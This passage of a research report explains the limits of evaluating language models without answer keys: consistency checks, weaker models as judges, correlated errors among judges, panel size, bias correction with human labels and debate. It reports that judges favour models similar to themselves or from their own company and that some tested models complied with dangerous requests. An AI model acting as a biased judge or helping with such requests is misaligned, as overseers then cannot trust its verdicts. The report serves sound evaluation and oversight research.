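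Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with their logical rewordings. GPT-5.2 answered the first prompt wrongly in 26.7% of pairs. It gave the same wrong answer to both prompts in 16.4% of all pairs, so the test missed about 60% of the errors in its first answers.

Because this check misses wrong answers that the model repeats, it can make an improvement look like a decline. When Zhou and colleagues told the DeepSeek Reasoner model to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 62% to 72%. Its rate of contradictions also rose, from 21% to 29%, while the share of pairs where it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29% to 14%. A tester without the answer key would have seen only the increase in contradictions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that high consistency often came with low accuracy.

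Some checks are better guides to accuracy than others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, and compared it with the forecasts' errors. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a 0.92 correlation with those errors. On questions based on news articles, the correlation was only 0.13 for the rewording check and −0.36 for the check on opposites. The comparison covered few models, and better models may be both more accurate and more consistent.

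Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A forecaster could perfectly pass checks on both reworded and opposite questions by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, which improved its results on the targeted checks but did not reliably reduce its errors. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

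The equivalent in a safety test is a model that helps with a dangerous request however the user words it. A test that looks only for changes from refusal to compliance would miss this failure. In LEST, the models complied with seven of the original requests, and the search for changes excluded those. The researchers could still recognise these cases as failures because they had chosen requests that a model should refuse. If nobody had known the requests were dangerous, the models' matching answers would have looked like evidence of reliability.

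## Weaker models grading stronger ones

Consistency checks miss any wrong answer that a model repeats, so testers still have to decide whether individual answers are acceptable. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model, called a *judge*. The judge is usually an established model and the model being tested is new, so the judge may well be the weaker of the two. For example, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies of GPT-5.4. Testers often report a judge's verdicts as if they were the truth.

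### A better model with a worse score

Suppose a new model answers 95% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The tester has no answer key, so they grade it against the answers of an older model, which is right 80% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of questions. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, and if their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they agree on another 0.6% of questions. The new model therefore scores about 77%, 18 points below its true accuracy.

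The result depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. The table keeps the same reference and the same 60%.

| Target's true accuracy | Score if errors are independent | Score if errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 72% |
| 80% | 66% | 92% |
| 90% | 73% | 86% |
| 95% | 77% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

If the target's errors are independent of the reference's, all the scores are too low but the ranking is right. If their errors overlap, the model that is only as good as the reference gets the highest score, and a perfect model scores lower than one that is right 90% of the time. A target gains a mark when it repeats one of the reference's mistakes and loses a mark when it corrects one.

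*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that grading models against a reference model's answers to yes-or-no questions completely reverses their ranking if every model is right wherever the reference is. Real models come close enough to this condition to affect rankings. When Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, supplied the answer key for ten leading models on a general-knowledge benchmark, their ranking changed a lot, though it did not fully reverse. An artificial reference that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the ranking almost intact.

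In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same bias when they used the best model from each of several companies as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges especially overrated other models from their own company.

### How alike the mistakes are

Kim and colleagues analysed data on more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has four options, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the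 rest.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more wrong answers. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

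Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeded what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

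They calculated agreement from the probability each model gave to every option, so two models that narrowly preferred different answers still counted as fairly similar.

The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Using a judge other than the model being graded therefore doesn't remove the bias.

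The models in both studies are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since three good judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled case.

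The same three judges did much worse on 300 comparisons from a safety dataset. They were right 71% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 65% for five small open models, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60.

### Panels of judges

A tester might hope to solve the problem by using several judges. When n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

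n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the three frontier models, this comes to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. The test deliberately included many cases that people disagreed about, so unanimous verdicts would probably be right more often on clearer cases.

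Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models were all wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the number expected from their pairwise correlations. No vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems.

Judges may also agree with one another more than with people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with human raters. Pairs of judges from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs did.

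### When a weaker reference exposes more

The errors of frontier models and small models overlap much less, with an average correlation of only 0.07 as measured by Hossain and colleagues. This favours using a weak model as the reference, provided the tester investigates its disagreements with the frontier model rather than treating them as proof of an error.

Suppose the target is a frontier model that chooses the wrong reply in 80 of 1,000 comparisons. The tester can compare its choices with those of another frontier model, also wrong in 80, or with those of a small model that is wrong in 340. Using the measured correlations in the formula for false agreement gives approximately:

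| Reference | Disagreements | Target's errors exposed | Flag precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 65 | 32 | 50% | 40% |
| Small model | 348 | 44 | 13% | 55% |

The small model exposes more of the target's errors, but someone has to read more than five times as many disagreements. If the small model's choices were used as the answer key without review, about a third of the key would be wrong.

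Mixing strong and weak judges has a similar effect. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the majority vote's accuracy from 67% to 71% on the safety comparisons. On the general comparisons, accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%, but the three best frontier models alone reached 93%.

### Claims that two models wrongly accept

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models agree on something false, using 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For a typical pair of models, fewer than 3% of the simple factual claims that both accepted were false. On three harder datasets, which covered reading comprehension, logical implication and film reviews, the figure ranged from 8% to 37% after the researchers adjusted for some models' tendency to answer yes to almost everything.

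Their *consistency floor* is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement. It counts the cases where both models accept a claim and its opposite, since one of the two must be false. Dividing this count by the number of agreements gives a minimum for the share that include a false claim. Suppose two models consider 100 claims, each paired with its opposite, and accept the same claim in 80 of the pairs. If both models accept the claim and its opposite in 6 of those pairs, then at least 6 of the 80 agreements, or 7.5%, include a false claim. On the hardest dataset, this method certified a minimum of 11% without any labels, while the real figure was 37%.

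The researchers also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Two probes wrongly accepted the same false claim 9% of the time, compared with 13% for the models' written answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The probes also contradicted themselves less often, so on the harder datasets the floor revealed only 5% to 39% of their shared errors.

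Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the overlap in errors came from the models' individual error rates, which choosing different families doesn't necessarily lower. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A tester would therefore learn more by measuring a pair's shared errors than by checking which companies made the models.

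A tester can also start with the agreed claims on which the probes are least confident. When the researchers examined the least confident 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall. Ranking claims this way needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

In all these tests, two models judged the same fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

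### The limit on saving human labels

A tester can correct for a judge's bias using a sample of human verdicts. Suppose the judge marks 8% of 100,000 replies as failures. People check 1,000 other replies from the same source and find that 5% are failures, while the judge marks 9% of them. The judge's figure is 4 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 8 − 4 = 4%.

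This correction is right on average however biased the judge is. But it is only precise if the judge's verdicts closely track people's, since otherwise the size of the correction depends heavily on which 1,000 replies people happened to check. Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased correction makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

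labels, where ρ is here the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the target, ρ² is at most ½. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can save no more than half of the human labels.

If a judge is no more accurate than the target, at most half of the replies it flags as failures actually are. Suppose the target fails on 50 of 1,000 replies. The judge then gives at least 50 wrong verdicts. If it catches 40 of the failures, it misses 10, so at least 40 of its wrong verdicts must be false alarms. However many failures the judge catches, it raises at least as many false alarms.

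For any judge that does better than guessing, it can be shown that

ρ² ≤ share of flags that are real × share of failures flagged

The first share is at most ½ and the second is at most 1, so ρ² is at most ½. The judge that catches 40 failures and raises 40 false alarms has a ρ² of 0.37, so each human label is worth about 1.6 human labels used without the judge.

When failures are rare, an evaluation can need many human labels even if a judge halves the number. Measuring a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 labels. A judge no more accurate than the target model could at best halve this to about 4,750.

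The savings in practice were usually smaller. On the general-knowledge benchmark, using a judge made each label worth less than two labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged conversations, the figure sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. On yes-or-no questions where the target is right whenever the judge is, the limit falls to 1.125, so the judge saves very few labels.

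A judge can agree with people at a high rate without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 95% of the target's replies are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but saves no labels.

The limit applies only to measuring how often a target fails. A weak judge can still help find the failures, since half of the failures it flags in the example are real.

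### Correction with known error rates

In this kind of correction, the human labels have to reveal the judge's error rates as well as the target's failures. If the tester already knows how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, the target's failure rate follows from the share of replies the judge flags:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

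The judge in the example flags 8% of replies. It catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 40 of the 950 acceptable replies, or 4.2%. The tester can therefore calculate the failure rate without new labels as (8 − 4.2) / (80 − 4.2), or 5%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the tester knows both rates exactly, there is no fixed limit on how many human labels the judge's verdicts can replace. With 1,000 human labels and another 100,000 verdicts from this judge, each human label would provide as much information as about 38 labels without the judge.

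But small errors in the rates can change the estimate substantially, especially errors in the false-alarm rate when failures are uncommon. If the tester takes this judge's false-alarm rate to be 5.2% instead of 4.2%, the estimated failure rate drops from 5% to 3.7%. Rates measured on an older target may also not apply to a new one, because judges grade some models more leniently than others. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and target against trusted answers.

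Shen and colleagues therefore use the human labels to estimate a plausible range for each rate, and keep the rates within those ranges during the calculation. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, about as much as 10% more labels would. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% on a safety dataset. In that experiment, however, Llama 3.3 70B was judging Alpaca 7B, a much smaller and older model. The result is good evidence that the method works with a strong judge, but it doesn't show how much the method would help a weak one.

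### Debate

Another approach is to help the judge through *debate*, in which models argue about an answer in front of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution and then, as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

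The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored the judges in a way that gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, with these results:

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7 to +14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14 points |
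| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1 point |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0 points |

The small gain for gpt-oss could easily be due to chance. For the first pair, the size of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions.

In the three successful pairs, the judge became less likely to accept a wrong solution. This is encouraging for safety testing, where an undetected failure is usually worse than a false alarm. The critic sometimes gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

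Comparing the pairs that improved with those that didn't, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had argued.

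Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a tester could save computing time by asking for a single critique. A second defence of the solution did not work as well as a critique, and neither did hearing from two independent proposers in the programming tests.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule. The critics' most common mistake was to approve a wrong solution, and a judge that relied on the critic would then have approved it too. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might help with research proposals and other work that is hard to check, but they haven't tested this.

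### When checking is easier than answering

Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but the limit on saving labels assumes that the two are about equally hard. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less time than solving a difficult one. In the debate experiments, the strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but could tell whether a solution was correct 76% to 91% of the time. Dorner and colleagues accept that a judge can save more than half of the labels when judging is easier, even if the target is the more capable model.

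A tester can sometimes make the judge's task easier by asking which of two replies is better instead of asking for a score. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the strongest models from one half-year judged those released in the next. Comparing replies predicted the newer models' capabilities more accurately than scoring each reply separately, and it made little difference which of the three strongest older models was the judge.

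But some answers are harder to check than others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models chose between a reply revised with a user's feedback and one revised without it. They were 15.5 percentage points less accurate on requests where they could not improve their own replies without feedback. A judge may therefore be least reliable on questions it would have struggled to answer itself.

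Skill at judging safety may have little to do with general ability. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that neither a model's scores on standard benchmarks nor its own behaviour consistently predicted how well it judged safety. On one dataset, the open model gpt-oss-20B was a poor judge of safety despite behaving very safely itself, while on another a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the opposite pattern. A tester choosing a judge therefore has to compare its verdicts with people's on the kind of request it will judge.
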